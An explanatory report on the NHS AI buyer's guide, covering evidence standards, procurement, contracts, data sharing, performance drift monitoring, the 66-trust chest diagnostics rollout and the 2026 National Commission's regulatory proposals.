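The buyer's guide adds four "safety credentials" to the performance figures. Robustness means that the model still makes reliable predictions when data contain errors or the situation is unusual. Fairness concerns the measures that stop the model from reproducing discrimination hidden in its training data. Explainability overlaps with Principle 7 of the code of conduct. Privacy concerns whether an attacker could use the model to learn about people in its training data, including whether a particular person was among them.

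Fairness is the hardest of the four to check from a supplier's summary, because an average can hide poor results for a small group. If ten of the 100 ill people in the illustration belong to one ethnic group and the model misses five of them, its overall sensitivity can still be 90%. A buyer has to ask for results by group, with enough cases in each for the results to be meaningful.

### Three cases from practice

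A buyer also needs to compare the product's performance with that of the system it would replace or the staff it would support. Joshi and Cushnan describe a hospital trust that tested a model for detecting lung nodules, small growths that may be cancer. The trust had planned to use the model in meetings where senior specialists discuss cancer patients, but it added little there because several experts had already reviewed each case. It was much more useful in a screening exercise on a broader group of patients, where clinicians who did not specialise in the chest were reading the images and the model picked up lung abnormalities that nobody was looking for.

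They conclude that the obvious comparison may not show where a product is most valuable. They mention only in brackets that the trust's use of the model could count as off-label, meaning outside the manufacturer's stated purpose. This point deserves more attention, because the best use the trust found was outside what the model's approval covered. Another trust that copied the idea would need new evidence and possibly a different product.

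Question 4 is whether good results in theory become benefits in a particular organisation. Joshi and Cushnan cite Google's system for detecting eye disease in people with diabetes, which was highly accurate in the laboratory but had problems in clinics. They don't explain what went wrong, but Google's researchers had published the reasons. In clinics in Thailand, the system rejected more than a fifth of the images because their quality was too low, often due to poor lighting, and slow internet connections caused delays. Rejecting a bad image is the right behaviour, and Principle 6 of the code seems to call for it, but a patient may then have to travel to another clinic unnecessarily. Sensitivity and specificity do not reflect these rejections if the test leaves out the images that the system could not read.

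The remaining case appears to be hypothetical. A product helps radiologists with diagnosis but connects only to the system that stores images, not to the radiology information system that organises their work. Radiologists have to open each patient's images by hand to see the result, and nothing marks the worrying ones. The X-ray tool would be useless if it were connected this way, because all it does is change the order of the queue.

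Question 4 also covers ordinary project management, such as whether the hospital has the right data in the right format and how computing costs will grow. Joshi and Cushnan suggest starting with a small pilot, perhaps alongside the old system, and asking the supplier for contacts at other organisations that use the product.

### Principle 8 and the NICE framework

For evidence that a product improves care, the buyer's guide relies on work that began with Principle 8 of the code. When the draft code appeared, the tiers of evidence were still being developed, according to the law firm DAC Beachcroft. The revised code stated that the evidence standards "will increase as the risk associated with the technology grows", as quoted by Pinsent Masons. It also asked for a business case with measurable indicators.

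The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which advises the NHS on treatments and technologies, published the Evidence Standards Framework in March 2019. NICE developed it with NHSX, Public Health England and the industry body MedCity. Joshi and four others wrote the chapter about it in Joshi and Morley's report. Randomised trials, the usual standard in medicine, are not always practical for software, so the framework sorts products into tiers by function. A tool that only communicates information needs relatively little evidence. Tools that diagnose, treat or actively monitor patients are in the highest tier, 3b, and need much more.

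A buyer finds the product's tier and then checks the supplier's evidence against the standards for that tier. The standards cover health outcomes and fit with existing care, and whether practitioners find the product credible, users accept it and it helps to reduce health inequalities. A separate part on costs includes a template for budget impact, which can get complicated when one organisation pays for the product and another makes the savings.

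NICE's 2019 framework covered AI only if the algorithm was fixed, meaning that it stayed the same until the supplier released a new version. Excluding adaptive algorithms was understandable, because evidence about one may no longer hold after it changes. The 2020 buyer's guide repeats this limit, but NICE removed it in 2022 when it revised the framework to cover adaptive algorithms. A buyer who relies on the guide alone would therefore wrongly conclude that NICE has no standards for them. The department's 2021 guide to good practice also refers suppliers to the framework, as Addleshaw Goddard noted.

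### Tools that write

Joshi and Cushnan wrote for buyers of models that classify scans or predict numbers. Hospitals now also buy ambient scribes, which listen to a consultation and use generative AI to draft the clinical note. Much of question 3 does not fit these scribes, because a note is not a positive or negative result and so sensitivity and thresholds do not apply in the usual sense. A buyer could count omissions and invented statements, but someone would have to compare each note with the recording and judge how serious each error is, since omitting a penicillin allergy is far worse than omitting small talk. A scribe may also produce a different note if it processes the same conversation again.

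The rest of the method applies better to scribes. Intended use may matter even more for a scribe, because a small added feature, such as suggesting a diagnosis, can change its legal status. In guidance from April 2025, NHS England treated scribes that summarise with generative AI as likely medical devices and expected suppliers and hospitals to follow DCB 0129 and DCB 0160. The MHRA published formal guidance on classifying these products in 2026, according to GMJ News' *UK Regulator Clarifies Classification Rules for Voice-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). If a scribe is only Class I, the manufacturer may have certified it without an audit, so the advice to check the evidence behind the mark applies in full.

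The comparison with current practice also applies here. Doctors' own notes contain gaps and mistakes, so the useful comparison is between the number of serious errors left after a doctor has checked the draft and the number in notes written without it. Measuring this requires a trial in real consultations, which a supplier's benchmark score can't replace.

### Can an ordinary NHS trust do this?

Joshi and Cushnan acknowledge that question 3 needs "relatively detailed technical knowledge of AI". They tell organisations without it to email the NHS AI Lab, which would point them to sources of help, but this was a weak safeguard even in 2020.

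A trust can do much of the work without specialists. Any careful manager can read the intended use, question a Class I label and request the safety case. Calculating the expected false alarms takes only the supplier's confusion matrix and an estimate of how common the disease is locally. Under DCB 0160, the trust must already involve a Clinical Safety Officer.

Checking the supplier's figures on local patients takes a lot of data. In the screening example, a trust would need 10,000 past cases with known outcomes to include 100 ill people. If the model found 90 of the 100, its true sensitivity could still be anywhere from about 83% to 95%, which is too wide a range to separate a good product from a mediocre one. Results for smaller ethnic groups would be too imprecise to be of much use. Many trusts could not assemble such a dataset for one purchase, let alone for every product on offer.

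It makes little sense for each trust to carry out its own external validation. Under question 1, Joshi and Cushnan recommend working at the level of a region or the whole country where organisations share a problem, and mention the savings from "doing things once". A national body could test each product on a large and varied dataset and publish the results by patient group and type of scanner. Trusts could then spend their time on a local pilot and on connecting the product to their own systems.

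## Buying the product, and watching it afterwards

Question 1 of the buyer's guide covers whether a trust needs an AI product, and questions 5 to 10 cover buying one and using it in the years that follow.

### Is AI the right answer?

Joshi and Cushnan want buyers to start with a problem, because the novelty of AI makes it easy to start with a product instead. They take five tests from guidance by the Government Digital Service and the Office for AI:

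1. The problem comes with a large quantity of data that a model could learn from.
2. The analysis is so large and repetitive that people would struggle to do it well.
3. Someone can check the model's outputs against the facts.
4. The outputs lead to action that achieves something in the real world.
5. The data are available, and the organisation can use them ethically and safely.

The hypothetical X-ray tool passes the first three tests easily, but the fourth is harder. If scans wait because nobody is on duty at weekends, a new rota would probably do more good than software.

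A problem can also pass all five tests and still have a cheaper solution, since none of them compares AI with the alternatives. NHS England's *AI buyer's guide assessment template* (2022), the form that accompanies the guide, does include a question on what makes AI a stronger choice "over and above other solutions".

The trust then needs a business case, which is hard to make when the product's benefits are uncertain. Minor conveniences for staff are not enough on their own to make the case credible. Joshi and Cushnan suggest measuring the current situation, running the product on the trust's own past data and then trying it in a small pilot. For the X-ray tool, the past data might show that urgent scans would have moved up the queue by ten hours on average, but only the pilot could show whether patients were treated sooner.

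### Staff support and ethics

Question 5 is about support from staff and patients. The people who will use the product should take part in every stage of the purchase, and the trust also needs help from its legal, commercial, IT, data protection, operations and human resources staff. The supplier should train users in the product's limitations as well as its functions. This advice is sound, but following it takes time from perhaps ten departments for one piece of software.

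Under question 6, the trust carries out a stakeholder impact assessment before it decides to buy. This resembles the analysis that Principle 7 of the code expects from developers, but the trust can consider its own patients and staff. Joshi and Cushnan also say that ethics matters for practical reasons, because clinicians tend to abandon technology that conflicts with their professional standards.

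### Competition and free trials

Question 9 applies the ordinary public purchasing rules of fairness, transparency and competition. A trust may, and often should, talk to suppliers early, because this can turn up companies it had not heard of. But it has to record why it spoke to particular suppliers or invited them to bid. In the invitation to tender, the trust should describe the problem without prescribing a product, and disclose known weaknesses in its data so that bidders can explain how they would deal with them.

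Free trials are the easiest way to get procurement wrong. A supplier may offer its product for free to win a customer or to learn how the product performs in real use. According to Joshi and Cushnan, any contract counts as a procurement even if the price is zero. They do not give the legal reasoning, but the rule makes practical sense. After a year of free use, the trust has connected the tool to its systems and trained its radiologists on it, so a competitor has to be much better to justify switching. The trust should therefore check before the trial starts that it could still hold an open competition at the end.

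### The contract

Question 10 of the buyer's guide mostly lists what a trust should settle before signing a contract. The trust has to know whether it is buying the product outright or licensing it, and what support is included. A service level agreement sets the quality and availability that the supplier must deliver. Payment can depend on stages or results, which moves some of the risk to the supplier. Because many AI companies are start-ups, the contract should also cover a change of owner and a handover to another supplier.

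Liability is harder to settle in advance. Joshi and Cushnan advise trusts to check what indemnities the supplier offers, what their own insurer covers and how the contract separates product failure from human error. Suppose the X-ray tool leaves a scan of a collapsed lung at the bottom of the queue and nobody reads it until Monday. If the supplier promised that the tool would catch 90% of such cases, one missed case does not show that the product failed. The hospital chose to let unflagged scans wait, and the patient will most likely complain to the hospital. NHS Resolution, which handles negligence claims against the NHS, published guidance on indemnity and liability for AI in September 2026, six years after the buyer's guide.

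Contracts should be as open as possible, because secrecy about commercial terms can damage public confidence. Joshi and Cushnan recommend announcing early that the NHS trust will publish the contract, or at least details of the partnership. A supplier that learns of this only after winning has reason to resist.

### Data sent back to the supplier

In data protection law, a controller decides why and how to use personal data, and a processor handles the data on the controller's behalf. The trust is normally the controller and the supplier the processor. Question 7 calls for a written contract that limits what the supplier may do. If the terms let the supplier use patient data to train new products, the supplier becomes a controller, even if the contract calls it a processor. The guide puts too much weight on consent as the legal basis for using data. NHS organisations normally rely on their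 public task when they use records for a patient's own care.

The data a trust sends back can also make the supplier's product more valuable. If radiologists at a trust correct the X-ray tool's mistakes on 20,000 scans, the supplier might use the corrections to train a better version. Joshi and Cushnan warn that the supplier could then sell that version to other hospitals for much more than the trust paid for the early one. This kind of development work may need separate consent from patients, and the MHRA may treat it as a clinical investigation that requires its own approval.

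Principle 10 of the code, on commercial strategy, was meant to make such deals fair. The department set out the details in five principles for agreements that involve NHS data. In short:

1. The use of the data must aim to improve care or the running of the NHS.
2. The terms must be fair to the organisation and to the NHS as a whole.
3. The agreement must not limit the NHS's ability to benefit from its data nationally.
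4. The agreement must be transparent.
5. The agreement must comply with the law and with privacy and security standards.

The second and third principles matter most to a buyer. The second is that the price, or the trust's rights to the results, should reflect the value of the trust's data. The third rules out a deal that benefits one trust but prevents others from using the same data or connecting their systems.

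None of this shows how much 20,000 corrected scans are worth to a trust. The buyer's guide leaves open what counts as good practice under Principle 10. It refers trusts to an NHSX centre for advice and promises a detailed policy framework "later in 2020". A trust negotiating in the meantime had principles but no prices or model clauses.

### Drift, updates and the end of use

A model's accuracy can decline after purchase because the patients or machines change while the model does not. Joshi and Cushnan call this performance drift. They recommend that the trust and the supplier agree on an acceptable margin at the start of the contract and keep checking that the product stays within it. The template also includes a question about whether monitoring must be continuous or periodic audits are enough.

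A drop in a tool's performance is hard to detect when there are few urgent cases. Suppose a trust takes 5,000 chest X-rays a month, of which 50 show something urgent, and the tool normally catches 90% of the urgent ones. The contract allows a drop of five percentage points, so a monthly figure below 85% triggers an investigation. With only 50 cases, an unchanged tool would fall below 85% by chance about one month in eight. If its true sensitivity dropped to 80%, the monthly figure would still be 85% or higher about one month in five, and no investigation would follow. A year of cases would show the drop much more clearly, but by then the trust would have been using a worse tool for months.

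The share of scans that the tool flags is quicker to check. At the expected 8%, the tool would flag about 400 scans a month. A jump to 15%, or 750 scans, could not plausibly be chance. But the share can stay at 8% while the tool flags the wrong scans, so the trust needs both measures. Radiologists still read every scan, so their reports show which urgent cases the tool missed. The contract should specify who compares those reports with the tool's output every month.

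Updates can fix drift but can also cause new problems. Joshi and Cushnan think a buyer should have more confidence in a supplier that installs updates automatically and remotely. That is right for security fixes, but a new version of the model is not quite the product the trust tested. A careful contract would require the supplier to give notice of any change to the model, with new performance figures and an updated safety case.

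If the product harms a patient or contributes to a wrong diagnosis, the trust reports the incident through the Yellow Card scheme, the MHRA's system for reporting problems with medicines and devices. The manufacturer has its own reporting duties. The trust should also know how it would run the service if the supplier went out of business.

The original contract should also cover decommissioning, since a trust has little bargaining power once it has decided to leave. It should specify whether the supplier deletes or archives the data, how the supplier proves it has done so, and who pays for storage. The trust needs its own copy in a format that other software can read. It also has to remove all of the supplier's access to its network, which is easy to forget when the project team has moved on.

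### The assessment template

NHS England's template puts the answers to all ten questions in one document, which serves as a brief for the people who decide. It has 86 numbered questions, not counting the background details. The numbering lets a trust send the data questions to its data protection officer and the performance questions to someone who understands statistics. Haris Shuaib and the AI Board at Guy's and St Thomas' devised the first version.

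The template has no scores or pass marks, so a trust can fill in every box and still have no agreed way to decide whether a weak answer on drift outweighs a strong one on price. The template is most useful for exposing gaps, because an empty box for "acceptable drift" is hard to overlook.

### What happened when 66 trusts bought AI

The best test of this kind of advice is a programme that NHS England launched in 2023, with £21 million to bring AI for chest diagnostics to 66 hospital trusts. The trusts bought the tools through 12 imaging networks, groups of hospitals that share radiology services. Some tools moved urgent scans up the queue, much like the X-ray tool in this example, and others marked abnormalities for the radiologist. A team led by University College London studied the purchases and early use through interviews, documents and observation of meetings, and published its evaluation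 in *eClinicalMedicine* in September 2025.

Contracting took four to ten months longer than planned. In June 2025, 18 months after the contracts were supposed to be complete, 23 of the 66 trusts were still not using the tools in clinical practice.

The researchers found several causes. Staff who chose the products had to work through a lot of highly technical information, which some found overwhelming. Clinicians were too busy to give the project much time. The tools had to work with old IT systems that differed between hospitals. Some staff were sceptical about AI or worried about who would be accountable for mistakes. National leadership, shared resources within the networks and dedicated project managers all helped.

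The evaluation did not test the buyer's guide, so it cannot show whether trusts that followed the guide did better. But a reader of the guide would have expected most of these problems, because Joshi and Cushnan had warned about connecting products to existing systems, the number of departments involved and the difficulty of changing how people work. They had also recommended buying at a larger scale, which the networks did. Joint buying did not remove the delays, perhaps because each hospital still had its own systems and approvals.

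The guide could not give staff time or expertise, and a form with 86 questions adds to the technical material they already struggled with. The researchers suggested a national shortlist of approved suppliers, which would help because much of the assessment would be done only once. The shortlist would also make it harder for new companies to enter the market, so someone would have to keep it up to date.

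### DTAC and the ageing guide

The Digital Technology Assessment Criteria (DTAC), introduced in 2021, are the NHS's baseline checks for digital health products. They cover clinical safety, data protection, technical security, interoperability, and usability and accessibility. A supplier can prepare most of its answers once and give them to every customer, so trusts can skip some of the questions in the template. But none of the five areas is specific to AI, and a product can meet the criteria without evidence that its model works on a particular hospital's patients. The criteria therefore complement, rather than replace, questions 3 and 8 of the buyer's guide.

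The government still listed the buyer's guide among its resources in January 2025, but parts of it are out of date. The online version bears the name of NHS England's Transformation Directorate, yet still refers readers to NHSX and gives the old 2023 deadline for CE marks. For purchasing law, a reader now needs the Procurement Act 2023, which took effect in February 2025. The advice on drift, exit and free trials is much less dated, since it depends little on particular rules.

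### The National Commission's proposals

The MHRA set up the National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare in September 2025 to advise on a new regulatory framework. Its chair, Alastair Denniston, is an eye doctor and professor of regulatory science who is credited as a contributor to the buyer's guide. The Commission gathered evidence from more than 12,000 people and published its report on 10 September 2026, according to the MHRA's *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026).

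Its central conclusion is that regulation relies too much on a single assessment before a product goes on sale. The Commission proposes staged authorisation, which the MHRA compares to the L-plates that learner drivers display in Britain. Hospitals would first use a new model under close supervision and tight limits, and the maker would get fuller authorisation once the model had proved safe in practice. Monitoring would continue for as long as the product was in use.

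HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility* describes the proposals most relevant to buyers. Contracts should state the manufacturer's and the healthcare provider's risk controls and regulatory commitments, so that frontline staff do not carry the whole burden after deployment. The health departments would develop a toolbox to help providers judge whether they are ready for AI. The table compares these proposals with the 2020 advice.

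| | What the buyer's guide left to each buyer | What the Commission proposes |
|---|---|---|
| First use | Run a small pilot and define success in advance | Staged authorisation, with early use at providers that are ready for it |
| Drift | Agree a margin with the supplier and check it | Continuous monitoring and more regular performance reports from manufacturers |
| Self-certified Class I products | Read the evidence yourself | A new classification system, with more oversight for some products |
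| Incidents | Report through Yellow Card | An improved Yellow Card scheme and safety information that the public can search |
| A supplier that falls short | Rely on the contract | Stronger MHRA powers, including fines |

The largest change is that a regulator would see the results. Under the guide, a trust that finds drift tells its supplier, and other customers may never hear of it. Regular reports would let the regulator combine evidence from many hospitals. Fifty urgent cases a month at one trust are too few to judge a tool by, but 20 such trusts would have 1,000.

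One risk of staged authorisation is that the hospitals best prepared for AI may not resemble the rest. In March 2026 the Commission discussed accrediting providers with high "AI readiness" for earlier access, according to its *Summary Minutes Sixth Meeting of National Commission* (2026). A tool that works well in a large teaching hospital with its own AI team could fail in a district hospital with older scanners, so the later stages would have to include hospitals of that kind.

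The government accepted all 44 recommendations on 6 October 2026. The MHRA's *Government backs recommendations of NHS doctors-led AI Commission* (2026) promises draft guidance on changes to AI devices by December 2026, a consultation on classification in 2027 and a full timetable by spring 2027. Some commitments are weaker than "accepted" suggests. On staged authorisation, for example, the government has agreed only to explore new pathways. The third phase of the AI Airlock, in which the MHRA and developers test regulatory methods on real products, will focus on monitoring after sale.

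Shuaib welcomed the emphasis on monitoring and reported that a system's performance can change once it is in routine use. He has a commercial interest, since he now runs Newton's Tree, a company that monitors AI in NHS hospitals, but his observation fits what Joshi and Cushnan wrote about drift. Jennifer Dixon, head of the Health Foundation and a member of the Commission, thought the real test would be whether the NHS has "the capacity, skills and systems" to introduce and monitor AI at scale, and the chest diagnostics programme gives some reason to doubt that it does.

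The proposed monitoring applies only to medical devices, and not every AI product in a hospital is one. HTN reports that under the MHRA's 2026 guidance, ambient scribes are not regulated as devices if they are intended only to transcribe, summarise, draft letters or suggest codes for a clinician to review. This departs from NHS England's 2025 guidance. Unless the Commission's proposed update to the definition of a device covers these scribes, a trust that buys one will have to write its own terms on errors, updates and exit into the contract.
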